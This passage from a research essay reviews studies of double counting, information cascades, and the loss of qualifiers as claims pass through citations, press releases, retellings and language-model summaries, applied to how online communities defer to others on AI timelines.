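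In a third experiment, the people tweeting discussed the evidence and made clear that it had shaped their opinion, and participants now gave more weight to separate sources. In the earlier experiments, someone who shared an article might have already held the opinion and added the article afterward. Someone who writes "I think AGI is likely by 2030, see this report" on a forum leaves the same doubt, which they could remove by writing "I think so because of this report, and I have no other reason."

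Sensitivity also varies between people. In a later study by Alister and others, separate sources had a small advantage overall, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred them. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports that figure and adds an experiment in which people saw more posts than usual. Participants read one post in favour of genetically modified crops and one against, then nine more in favour, three at a time, and rated their agreement after each set. The favourable posts cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout.

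Agreement rose by about the same amount in both groups after the first three extra posts. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who kept seeing the same one. The analysis included 132 people, and the pattern recurred among 146 others who read posts against the crops.

So people can learn to ignore a repetitive source, but in these experiments they did so late. Participants became more confident after the repeated expert's first three extra posts, and they did not later reverse that increase. Someone who discounted the repetition from the start would not have become more confident at all after those posts. The researchers also excluded people who failed memory checks, including some who thought the repeated expert was several people. People who make that mistake are the most likely to double-count, so real readers may do somewhat worse.

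### Laboratory games with a right answer

Economists use games in which participants earn money for accuracy, because nobody can score an opinion about genetically modified crops as right or wrong. In the standard version, which Anderson and Holt developed in 1997, players guess in turn which of two possibilities is true, as in the original cascade model. Players often form cascades, but researchers cannot tell from these guesses whether the players are double-counting.

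Dasaratha and He (2019) report in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* that Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-analysis found players in such games give others' choices too little weight to maximize their own earnings. Mercier and Morin (2019) likewise conclude in *Majority rules* that people usually rely too much on their own opinion when they disagree with a majority.

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, designed a game that exposes double counting. Each of 168 students received a number, the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and estimated the sum of that number and all the numbers earlier players had received. Students could see earlier players' estimates but not their numbers, and they earned more for closer estimates.

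In one treatment, the students played one at a time. The previous player's estimate should already include all the earlier numbers, so each player only had to add their own. About 75% of players did this. They earned £18.25 on average, and would have earned £16.99 if they had relied on their own numbers alone.

Some of the others added up several earlier estimates, and in one game the total passed 1,800 before later players brought it back towards zero. An early mistake also affected everyone who sensibly built on it. From the fourth turn on, 75% of players followed the rule that would have been right if nobody had made a mistake, but only 17% gave the right answer.

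In the other treatment, four students played at the same time in each of six rounds. Suppose the first four receive 4, 8, −6 and 4, which add up to 10, and state those numbers. The next four receive −2, −4, 6 and −6. Each adds their own number to the 10 they can see, so they state 8, 6, 16 and 4, which add up to 34. The eight private numbers add up to only 4, because each of the second four estimates includes the first round's 10. A player in the third round has to remove three of those four copies:

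34 − 3 × 10 = 4

The player then adds their own number. A player who instead adds up all eight estimates gets 10 + 34 = 44, and later players may repeat the mistake with larger numbers.

About 35% of players subtracted in the third round, where the need to do so was easiest to see, compared with 16% over all the rounds that required it. By the end of most games, estimates were about ten times too far from zero. Players would have earned considerably more by ignoring everyone else, and the best correction would have been to discount what they inferred from others by 98%.

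The difference between the treatments matters for forums because relying on the latest all-things-considered view works only if people speak strictly in turn. When four people reply to the same post before seeing one another's replies, there is no single latest view. Each reply partly reflects the original post, so a reader has to subtract the overlap. Most students in the experiment by Eyster and colleagues failed to do this even though the task required only simple arithmetic, and forum members have no formula for how much overlap to remove.

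Not every game produces this error. In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021), players took turns stating what they believed a good was worth, after seeing a private signal and the earlier statements. The results fitted a model in which people are overconfident in their own information, and did not fit redundancy neglect, the economists' term for this kind of double counting. This agrees reasonably well with the result for students who played one at a time, most of whom did not double-count, but it is weaker evidence about people who speak simultaneously.

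### More connections, less accuracy

If people don't correct for overlap between opinions, they could become less accurate when they see more of them. Dasaratha and He tested this with 1,040 online participants in groups of 40, who took turns guessing which of two directions a computer had chosen. Each participant had a private signal that was right 69% of the time. The chance of seeing any given earlier guess was 25% in a sparse network and 75% in a dense one. Each network type had 130 groups.

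The researchers had decided in advance to compare the last eight people in each group. Those in sparse networks guessed correctly 78% of the time, and those in dense networks 73%. Relying on private signals alone would have given 69%, so other people's guesses helped about twice as much in sparse networks. Perfect reasoners would have been right at least 97% of the time near the end of a dense network, so both kinds of group failed to use most of the available information.

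A second experiment, with 624 participants, tested whether dense networks did worse simply because people struggled to process so many guesses. The first 32 people in each group saw only their private signals, so their guesses were independent. Later participants saw either 25% or 75% of those guesses.

| Source of the earlier guesses | Correct after seeing 25% | Correct after seeing 75% |
|---|---|---|
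| People who had also seen others' guesses | 78% | 73% |
| People who had seen only their own signals | 68% | 73% |

Seeing more guesses improved accuracy when the guesses were independent, so the number of guesses was not the problem. The 68% figure was probably lower because the participants were less careful. The first 32 people in the second experiment followed their own signals correctly only 82% of the time, compared with 94% for people who went first in the original experiment.

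Other results point to double counting. Groups in dense networks were more often nearly all right or nearly all wrong. When the last eight people went against their own signals, they were right 82% of the time in sparse networks but 71% in dense ones. Each misleading signal among the first eight people also seemed to do 2.5 percentage points more damage in dense networks, although this result was only suggestive (p = 0.09).

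The same participants also relied heavily on their own signals, going against them only 37% as often as fully naive players would have. Eyster and Rabin had pointed out that people can copy others too little overall and still double count, so this experiment need not conflict with the ones on overconfidence.

Participants in positions 10 to 20 were slightly more accurate in dense networks, and average accuracy over all 40 positions did not differ reliably. Early in a discussion, opinions are few and overlap little, so seeing more of them is useful. But density harms people who arrive after many others have read the same opening posts.

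The shape of a network also seems to matter. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, had groups guess repeatedly and found that people responded too little to new information and copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. In an earlier version, Agranov and co-authors reported that networks built around one person connected to everyone often did poorly, even when most private signals were accurate. Members of a community that relies on a few famous forecasters might therefore double-count those forecasters or overlook an obscure colleague with better evidence.

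### How an online community compares

Discussions of AI timelines have several of the features that led to double counting in the experiments. Nobody can directly observe when AGI will arrive. Many forum members read the same prominent posts, and several may respond before seeing one another's responses. Newcomers often do not know how opinion in the field is distributed, so they can easily mistake a view they have often encountered for a common one.

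The forums also have habits that should help. When members label their independent impressions, readers are in a situation similar to the second experiment by Dasaratha and He, in which seeing more guesses improved accuracy. Links to sources protect readers less reliably. A reader who finds the same report linked in five posts can suspect an overlap, but people in the first two experiments by Alister and colleagues saw repeated links and still failed to discount them. Links help more if writers also say how much of their view depends on the report.

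The participants in all these experiments were students or members of the public, who usually had a few minutes for each judgement. People who debate probabilities as a hobby may be better at spotting a shared source, especially if someone points it out in the comments. They may also be more attached to their own models of AI progress, and so make the opposite mistake of learning too little from one another. In that case, their timelines would stay further apart than the evidence warrants, and double counting would explain less of any agreement.

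Shared sources were easier to spot in the experiments with articles and tweets than in real life, because they were named every time. In the opening example, the conference speaker credited only "people who have studied the trends", and the grant applicant credited nobody. Even a student who always discounted shared sources would not have known that the talk and the grant application both relied on one LessWrong post. The amount of double counting outside the laboratory therefore depends partly on how often people omit their sources.

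## Studies of claims passed on in science, the press and AI summaries

Most studies measuring which qualifiers and sources writers leave out are in medicine, where researchers can compare a later text with the paper it describes. In these studies, claims were often stated more strongly as they spread, but later summaries were much more likely to include a caveat when an early one did.

### A hypothesis that became a fact

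Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease. Many papers have stated that patients' muscle fibres produce beta-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that addressed this claim. These papers cited one another 675 times. Greenberg recorded what each paper said, which papers it cited in support, and whether it backed or weakened the claim. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

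Part of the claim was that beta-amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear. One paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg calls this citation transmutation, the conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Twenty-seven papers presented this timing as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Of their 37 supporting citations, nine were to papers that did not address timing.

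Authors also overlooked contrary evidence. Four papers with original data supported the main claim and six weakened or refuted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain this, because the laboratory that produced all four supportive papers also produced two of the six critical ones. Two of the supportive papers probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other, so a reader could easily have counted one set of results twice.

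By 2007 the 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 paths, where a path is any chain of citations from one paper to another. Paths far outnumber citations because each new citation can extend many existing chains. Paths are more useful for finding bottlenecks than for measuring how much citing took place, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group.

Greenberg then asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 grant proposals it had funded, and received nine. Eight of them ignored contrary data or misused citations in one of these ways. One justified its focus on beta-amyloid by stating as fact that the protein accumulates early. It cited one paper that offered this only as a hypothesis and another that cited the first to call it likely. The grant applicant in the opening example, who changed "could" to "likely", made a similar mistake. The nine proposals seemed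 to be the ones most relevant to the claim, so they are weak evidence about grants in general.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade. But the contrary data were in print for years, which should have broken a rational cascade. Greenberg suggests the belief survived because researchers may not have known about the critical papers, which no review article mentioned, and because repeating the accepted view may have helped them publish and win grants. The second reason is a reward for conformity, not a cascade. The network covers a single claim, which Greenberg chose partly because it was widely accepted, so it shows that citation can turn a hypothesis into accepted fact, but not that this is common.

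### Press releases and the news

To estimate how often claims are distorted as they are passed on, researchers need many claims chosen without regard to whether they were distorted. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected all 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued about published studies in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article it described and with any resulting news stories, 668 in total.

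The team coded causal claims on a seven-level scale. Its upper levels run from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They counted a text as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than any claim in the article's abstract or discussion. They used similar scales for advice to readers and for conclusions about humans drawn from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

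| Type of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from other subjects | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news therefore seems to have come from press releases, which scientists had usually approved. The study is observational, so some feature of certain journal articles could have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. The percentages also count only claims that became stronger, not cases where a press release was more cautious than its journal article, so they cannot show whether claims became more certain overall.

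*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), a second study by the same team, provides evidence on the other side. The team coded 534 press releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. These exaggerated advice in 23% of cases and causal claims in 21%, less often than the university releases did. The researchers then combined both sets to see what happened to caveats, such as a warning that the study could not establish cause.

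When a press release included a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Of the releases with such a caveat, 63% led to at least one news story, compared with 47% of those without. Exaggeration did not reliably increase coverage. An author who keeps a claim's conditions in a summary may therefore lose no readers, and gives later writers wording to copy.

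But even when a press release included a caveat, more than half the stories left it out. Only about one release in seven had a caveat, and the researchers warn that journalists might ignore caveats more often if they became routine. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims had become less common, though the timing alone does not show that the research caused the improvement.

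### Retelling and shortening

A speaker may drop an "if" because time is short. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the effect of shortening a text from that of passing it through several people. They hired online workers to summarise 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each chain, the first worker cut an abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on down to 64. Other workers cut the original abstract directly to each length.

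The researchers listed the facts in every abstract and coded whether each summary kept each fact in full, kept the gist but lost much of the detail, left it out, or contradicted it. Summaries at the end of a chain stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length, so retelling reduced accuracy beyond any effect of the length limit. But when an intermediate summary was good, later summaries were less distorted than direct ones, probably because someone had already picked out the essentials. Summaries that kept more of the original key phrases were also less distorted, which is a reason to quote a forecast instead of paraphrasing it.

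People lose even more information when they pass it on in conversation. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), the first person in each of 15 chains read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on to the tenth. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the transcripts. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces, of which 13 reached the next conversation and three reached the end, all distorted. After the first two steps, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every retelling. At that rate, about a fifth of what survived to the third speaker would reach the tenth (0.8⁷ = 0.21).

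Positive statements about triclosan were lost faster than negative ones. Curves fitted to the data imply that by the tenth speaker about 24% of the negative statements remained, but only 11% of the positive ones. Most participants began with some concern about chemicals in food and cosmetics, and people who rated triclosan as riskier tended to pass on a more negative message, though the correlation was weak (0.25). The researchers measured these ratings after the conversations, so the message may have shaped people's opinions as well as the reverse. If speakers do favour what fits their own view, a community that already expects AGI soon would lose the reasons to expect it later faster than the reasons to expect it soon, and a sceptical community would do the opposite.

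Moussaïd and colleagues did not code qualifiers separately, so their 20% figure does not measure how often conditions were lost. Their chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first speaker, and 87% at the tenth. Some chains ended up discussing Greenpeace protests and others breastfeeding. Retelling alone would therefore tend to make AI timelines diverge. If many people give the same date, something other than retelling must be keeping their answers the same, such as a prominent post they can all reread or evidence they have all seen.

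### Summaries by language models

Many people now read research through a language model's summary, which adds another retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They coded a summary as broader if the original did none of the following and the summary did at least one: apply a finding to a whole category without saying how many of its members it applied to, state a result in the present tense instead of the past, or make a recommendation instead of only describing. One abstract, for example, reported that two doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in a defined group of young patients. A model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for youths with the disease.

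This study counted changes in both directions. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Summaries broader than the abstract | Summaries narrower than the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 |

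Broader summaries clearly outnumbered narrower ones for every model here. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Human experts who summarised full articles for a medical newsletter did not broaden them significantly. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. However, the coding is strict enough that changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening, and many of the broader summaries still contained words such as "may" and "suggests".

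All these models are now old, and tests from late 2026 had more mixed results. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that AI systems wrote after searching many documents. An automated pipeline extracted each report's main conclusions, searched the cited documents for evidence for and against them, and scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one set of research questions, 93% of the conclusions from Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more, the level the researchers treat as materially misleading, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 27% for GPT Sol 5.6. Claude models had been the most faithful in the 2025 test, so a model that summarises single papers well may still overstate the combined findings of many.

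Models can also omit a qualification that they identify correctly when asked directly. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave GPT-6-Astra 40 research questions that earlier papers had not answered. The model correctly classified 98% of them as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. When Zyskind built the answers from the model's classifications and separate checks of each cited paper, the figure rose to 95%.

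Some recent models instead qualify claims too much when the task changes. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. Two doctoral students who checked its work against the full papers found that the retractions mostly corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added almost no qualifications. A writer who asks a model to tidy a forecast could therefore get back quite different claims from one who asks it to anticipate critics.

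Language models may still have made published writing less cautious overall. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "likely" became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. This would be consistent with models removing hedges, but word counts cannot show whether any particular claim lost a qualifier it needed.

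### How to trace a claim

These studies suggest a procedure that works for any claim, including a forecast about AI. The first step is to follow links and citations back to the earliest statement, a text that contains its own reasons for the claim rather than a reference to someone else's. The person checking the claim saves a copy of that text, because authors edit posts, and lists the exact wording of every qualifier: conditions, probabilities, hedges, definitions and dates.

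The next step is to write a rule for collecting later uses of the claim, and to fix it before anyone reads them. The rule should name the search terms, the venues and the period, and should cover texts that dispute the claim. Someone who starts with a memorable misquotation and looks for more will find them, but will not learn how many writers quoted the claim correctly.

Two people then code each use separately, ideally without knowing who wrote it. Liao and colleagues provide useful categories, since they recorded whether a revision kept, strengthened, weakened, narrowed, retracted or dropped each claim. For the sentence "If scaling continues, AGI could arrive by 2030", the coding might look like this:

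| Later wording | "If scaling continues" | "Could" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI could come by 2030 if scaling holds up | Kept | Kept | Unchanged |
| AGI could arrive by 2030 | Dropped | Kept | Stronger |
| AGI will arrive by 2030 if scaling continues | Kept | Dropped | Stronger |
| AGI could arrive by 2030 if scaling continues and chips stay cheap | Kept, with a condition added | Kept | Weaker |

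The coders also note which text each writer relied on and whether the writer linked to it. Even with a correct link, the writer may misdescribe the source. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* distinguishes errors in a reference's details from errors in what the citing text says about its source, and the second kind is harder to spot.

Suppose a search finds 40 later uses, of which 12 are stronger than the original, four are weaker and 24 are unchanged. The net drift towards certainty is (12 − 4)/40, or 20% of uses. Comparing texts of similar length, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did, helps to separate the effects of retelling from those of shortening. If writers who worked from the original kept the "if" and those who worked from a conference talk dropped it, the talk is the probable cause.

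A writer may omit a condition because it has since come true or because the previous paragraph stated it, so coders need to check the date and read the surrounding text. They should also estimate how much the omission changes the forecast, as in the earlier example of AGI by 2030. The search will miss most conversations and unpublished grant applications, although qualifiers may be most easily lost there.

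## What forum members report about deferring on AI timelines

A text seldom shows whether its author worked out a forecast or borrowed it, so finding out usually requires asking. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum reported whose views on AI timelines they deferred to, and others have described their own habits in posts and comments. Many of them relied on the same few specialists. It is much less clear that this made timelines shorter, and one of those specialists argued that copying had made them longer.

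### Borrowed dates

In a 2022 post, Clarke suggested that everyone's knowledge of timelines might come from about ten people, and listed several possible harms. People might hold their timelines too firmly because they thought they had more evidence than they did. The community might believe it had largely settled the question only because its members kept hearing the same views. Small groups that talked mostly among themselves might converge on a date for no good reason. And people who never explained how they deferred would have no chance to notice that they were doing it badly. Clarke did not think convergence within a group was always bad, since it can be useful for different groups to plan for different dates.

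Evan Gaensbauer replied with a story from 2018, when more than a dozen people told Gaensbauer that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When Gaensbauer asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Gaensbauer asked further and traced the belief back to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning, but the prediction came true about a year later.

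Gaensbauer told the story from memory and had forgotten the threshold, so nobody can check the account. If it is accurate, a dozen people were relying on one source, which was right, and someone who counted them as twelve independent opinions would have reached the correct conclusion with too much confidence. Gaensbauer also reported that people in online discussions rarely said whom they were deferring to, even when asked, and that some said only that they had heard it from a lot of people.

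### The 2022 survey

Clarke's post linked to a survey that Kokotajlo had suggested and anyone could answer. Clarke (2023) reported the results in *Deference on AI timelines*. Respondents ranked the three people they deferred to most, and could include themselves. The top two answers were Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy forecast AI from the growth of computing power, and "inside view", a forum term for one's own independent impression. Each was at least twice as common as any of the rest.

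Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next. Respondents named each roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list. Clarke also weighted the answers, giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, but this changed the order only slightly.

Some of these specialists rely on similar assumptions, so counting them separately would overstate how many sources the community had. Clarke and a colleague therefore put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one group, and Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. *AI timelines deference*, the web page for their analysis, lists writing the same report and repeatedly expressing similar views in public as signs that people belong together. Counted this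 way, the five specialists respondents named most often were three sources.

When someone averages opinions, the result depends on whether people who share a source are counted separately or as one. Suppose five friends give medians of 2050, 2050, 2050, 2035 and 2030, and the three who say 2050 all took the date from one report. The average of the five answers is 2043, but the average of the three sources is about 2038. A newcomer who doesn't know about the report will settle on a date about five years later than one who does. The best figure may lie in between, because if the three friends compared the report with its rivals, their choice is some evidence that it is good.

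The survey partly supports Clarke's suspicion. A few names dominated, but Clarke found more variety than expected, and more people who claimed a view of their own. The respondents were volunteers, and Clarke doubted that they were representative of forum users, let alone of the people who make decisions based on timelines.

The survey also collected only names, so a respondent who adopted Cotra's median unchanged could have given the same answer as one who moved a year towards it. The answers don't show whether people who relied on the same specialist gave the same date or remembered that specialist's conditions. The results also date from the month before ChatGPT appeared, and new evidence since then may have changed whom people trust and how much they need to trust anyone.

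### Who really has an inside view?

Clarke suspected that people with an inside view were more eager to respond to the survey, partly because it is "cool" to have one. A commenter, jtm, thought the same pressure could affect even anonymous answers, since people may not like admitting to themselves that they have no view of their own. The survey might then show whom people claim to defer to.

One respondent's later comment fits this suspicion. The respondent could not remember answering "inside view" but thought it likely, and admitted having been too eager to claim one. They wrote that they really had confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Cotra's dates of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's estimate of five or seven years had reached them indirectly, although they would have given both less weight if they had come across them for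 the first time.

Others made similar admissions. Emrik, who had warned that technical reasons can disguise trust in the speaker, had found the argument for AI being dangerous sensible in 2014 and 2015, but had mostly been deferring to Yudkowsky, who seemed much smarter. Clarke admitted to having often mistaken deference for being persuaded by reasons.

These recollections come from people who chose to discuss deference, and someone who had carefully built their own forecast had less reason to comment. But they suggest that the survey undercounted deference, and Clarke gave another reason to think so. Some of the less popular specialists probably deferred to the popular ones, so a respondent who named an obscure forecaster may have been relying on Cotra without knowing it. The survey may also have overcounted deference, because someone who had studied Cotra's report and judged its reasoning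 for themselves might have named her when they agreed with it. Clarke acknowledged that respondents may have differed on what counts as deference.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2022 that many people gave Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk too much weight. He pointed to the strong reaction to a post in which Yudkowsky presented humanity as almost certain to die. The post contained no substantial new arguments, so Garfinkel concluded that readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky held this view. That is plausible, but people may also discuss a famous researcher's despair at length because it is news, without changing their own estimates.

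Garfinkel mainly cited dramatic predictions that Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence, including an early belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples. A critic replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people should defer to Yudkowsky more on which ideas to take seriously than on exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that the probabilities had become the main question, since people should make different decisions if the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% than if it is 99%.

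The critic also warned that judging people by their track records could create chains of deference. Someone who reports an all-things-considered view will usually stay closer to other people's opinions and make fewer conspicuous mistakes than someone who reports an independent impression. If readers trust the more cautious person, they defer to someone who is already deferring to others, and people with original ideas lose influence.

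In *The problem of graceful deference*, a November 2025 post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalled working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. If anyone asked why in 2016, Benson-Tilsen would explain how the subject might help people control advanced AI. Looking back, Benson-Tilsen wished the answer had begun with the fact that Yudkowsky was working on it. The explanation was also true, but it hid that Benson-Tilsen had adopted the priority from someone else.

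Benson-Tilsen thinks that many people deferred in this way, and that the field therefore put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied the strategic questions first. Wei Dai had criticised several of Yudkowsky's judgements at the time and wanted to know why others had missed the problems. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of those questions could take a career to master, and that newcomers have to defer on most of them but should work to defer less.

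### Funders and long projects

The same post applies this argument to timelines. According to Benson-Tilsen, most resources for reducing the risk of extinction from AI go to work that assumes AGI will arrive in less than a decade. Benson-Tilsen considers the consensus behind this assumption somewhat overconfident, and less real than it looks because some people who repeat it have no reasons of their own that they could defend in a debate.

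One commenter described how this also affects funding. The commenter had discussed human intelligence enhancement, which would take decades to produce benefits, with more than five people connected to funders in or near the AI safety community, and recalled that every one of them said the idea did not matter because timelines were short.

The commenter evidently cared about such projects, and the funders have not given their side. The funders may have studied the evidence themselves, or they may have meant that work on AI was more urgent. But a long project could still be useful if AGI arrives late. A funder who concludes "it doesn't matter" just because "timelines are short" is treating a probability as a certainty, whether or not the timeline came from someone else.

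### Did copying make timelines longer?

In 2021 Kokotajlo made nearly the opposite complaint in the discussion of his LessWrong question *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, in which he had described forecasts of 20 years or more as "long timelines". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this made a radical position sound like the consensus. He was worried about information cascades, because hardly anyone had published a solid defence of the view that AGI was less than 20 years away.

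Kokotajlo replied that neither side had a consensus to claim, and the two agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long". He added that cascades were one of the main reasons people's timelines weren't shorter. He offered three pieces of evidence and called two of them weak. In a poll he had run, inside views pointed to earlier dates than all-things-considered views did. He also said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often kept quiet or were evasive about their arguments because they feared spreading dangerous information, and that the public thought early dates were crazier than late ones.

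The poll, from *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), asked readers to imagine that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016 and to give the probability that researchers would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. Transformative AI meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The poll didn't ask for a date, but the answer affects a person's timeline because it shows how likely they think it is that more computing power would be enough. Cotra's forecast implied a probability of about 50% and a median of around 2050. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who said 80% but otherwise agreed with Cotra should have a median of around 2040.

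Kokotajlo's own answers were 99% on his inside view and 90% overall, which reduces the odds from 99:1 to 9:1. He gave several reasons for the lower figure, including humility, possibilities he had not thought of and other people's judgement. For the inside view, the poll likewise asked readers to set aside unknown unknowns and biases as well as disagreement with their peers. The gap between the two views therefore doesn't show how much people deferred, because someone who ignored other people's opinions might still make some of the same adjustment. The voters had also just read a long argument for a high probability, which could have raised their inside views more than their overall ones.

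Even a gap caused entirely by deference would not be a cascade, since people could still be giving their own evidence some weight. Kokotajlo's point about silence is stronger. If people who expect early dates keep them private, everyone else hears a sample of opinion skewed towards late dates, which can make timelines too long even if each listener weighs what they hear sensibly.

Some people with longer timelines also had their own reasons. One participant in the same discussion argued that the internet had transformed the stock market without speeding up economic growth, and that automating work was harder than impressive demonstrations suggested. The participant's main example, that computers could not yet transcribe speech reliably, is now out of date. These forecasts now look too late, but that does not show that people copied them, since someone can reason independently and still be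 wrong.

Deference changes a community's average timeline only when some people have more influence than others, and it can make the average earlier or later. Suppose three people have medians of 2030, 2045 and 2060. If each moves halfway towards the group's average, their medians become mid-2037, 2045 and mid-2052, which are closer together but have the same average. If they all defer to the person who says 2030 and move halfway towards that date, the average becomes seven and a half years earlier. It would become later by the same amount if they deferred to the person who says 2060.

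Kokotajlo and Benson-Tilsen may therefore both be right, since they described the community four years apart. In 2021, someone who expected AGI very early and deferred to Cotra would have moved to a later date. By 2025, according to Benson-Tilsen, the community generally presumed that AGI would come within a decade, so a doubter who deferred to it would have moved to an earlier date. There were signs of pressure towards earlier dates by 2022. Commenting on Clarke's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described "anti-deference", in which people in AI safety reject the views of outside sceptics such as Gary Marcus, and might even respond to a sceptic's doubts by expecting AGI sooner.

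In 2026, a forum member who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years wrote that taking other people's views into account made their median forecast somewhat later. It also raised the probability they gave to very early dates, because other people's forecasts were more spread out than the member's own.

### The case for deferring

Nobody can become an expert on most of the questions that affect their life. Benson-Tilsen's examples range from which food is safe to whether a car rental company is any good, and people mostly do well by trusting others who have looked into such things. Garfinkel similarly argued that someone with ten hours to judge an application of nanotechnology would be foolish to ignore the people who had already studied it.

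Some simple arithmetic shows how much a newcomer to timelines could gain. Suppose their own estimate typically misses by 15 years and a specialist's by eight, and the two errors are unrelated. To get the best average, the newcomer weights each estimate by one over its squared error, so their own view gets 22% of the weight:

(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/8²) = 0.22

The combined estimate is typically off by 7.1 years, less than half the newcomer's original error. Now suppose the newcomer hears the specialist's date from three friends and mistakes them for three independent specialists. The weight on the newcomer's own view falls to 9%. This double counting raises the typical error only to 7.4 years, but the newcomer now thinks it is 4.4, which is the overconfidence Clarke worried about.

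This assumes that the newcomer can tell who the specialists are and that they do not all share the same bias. Emrik compared the problem to asking string theorists whether string theory is true. They know the most about it, but few would have entered the field without already finding it promising. Clarke saw little reason to expect people who build AI to be unusually good at predicting it, and was glad that respondents had given little weight to surveys of AI researchers, many of whose answers seemed inconsistent.

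Deferring to specialists also doesn't settle the question, because they disagree too much. *AI Timelines* records a debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, each of whom had spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely, Kokotajlo gave a median of four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. A newcomer who deferred to one of them would get a timeline that depended on whom they chose. One who gave weight to all three would get a wide range of dates rather than a confident forecast of AGI by 2030.

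### Saying whom one defers to

As a remedy, Clarke suggested that people keep deferring but say so. In Clarke's examples, a person might say that they put their own numbers into Cotra's model for half an hour and got 2030, without checking all its assumptions. They might say that they just defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. Clarke also advised people who ask for someone's timeline to ask how that person arrived at it.

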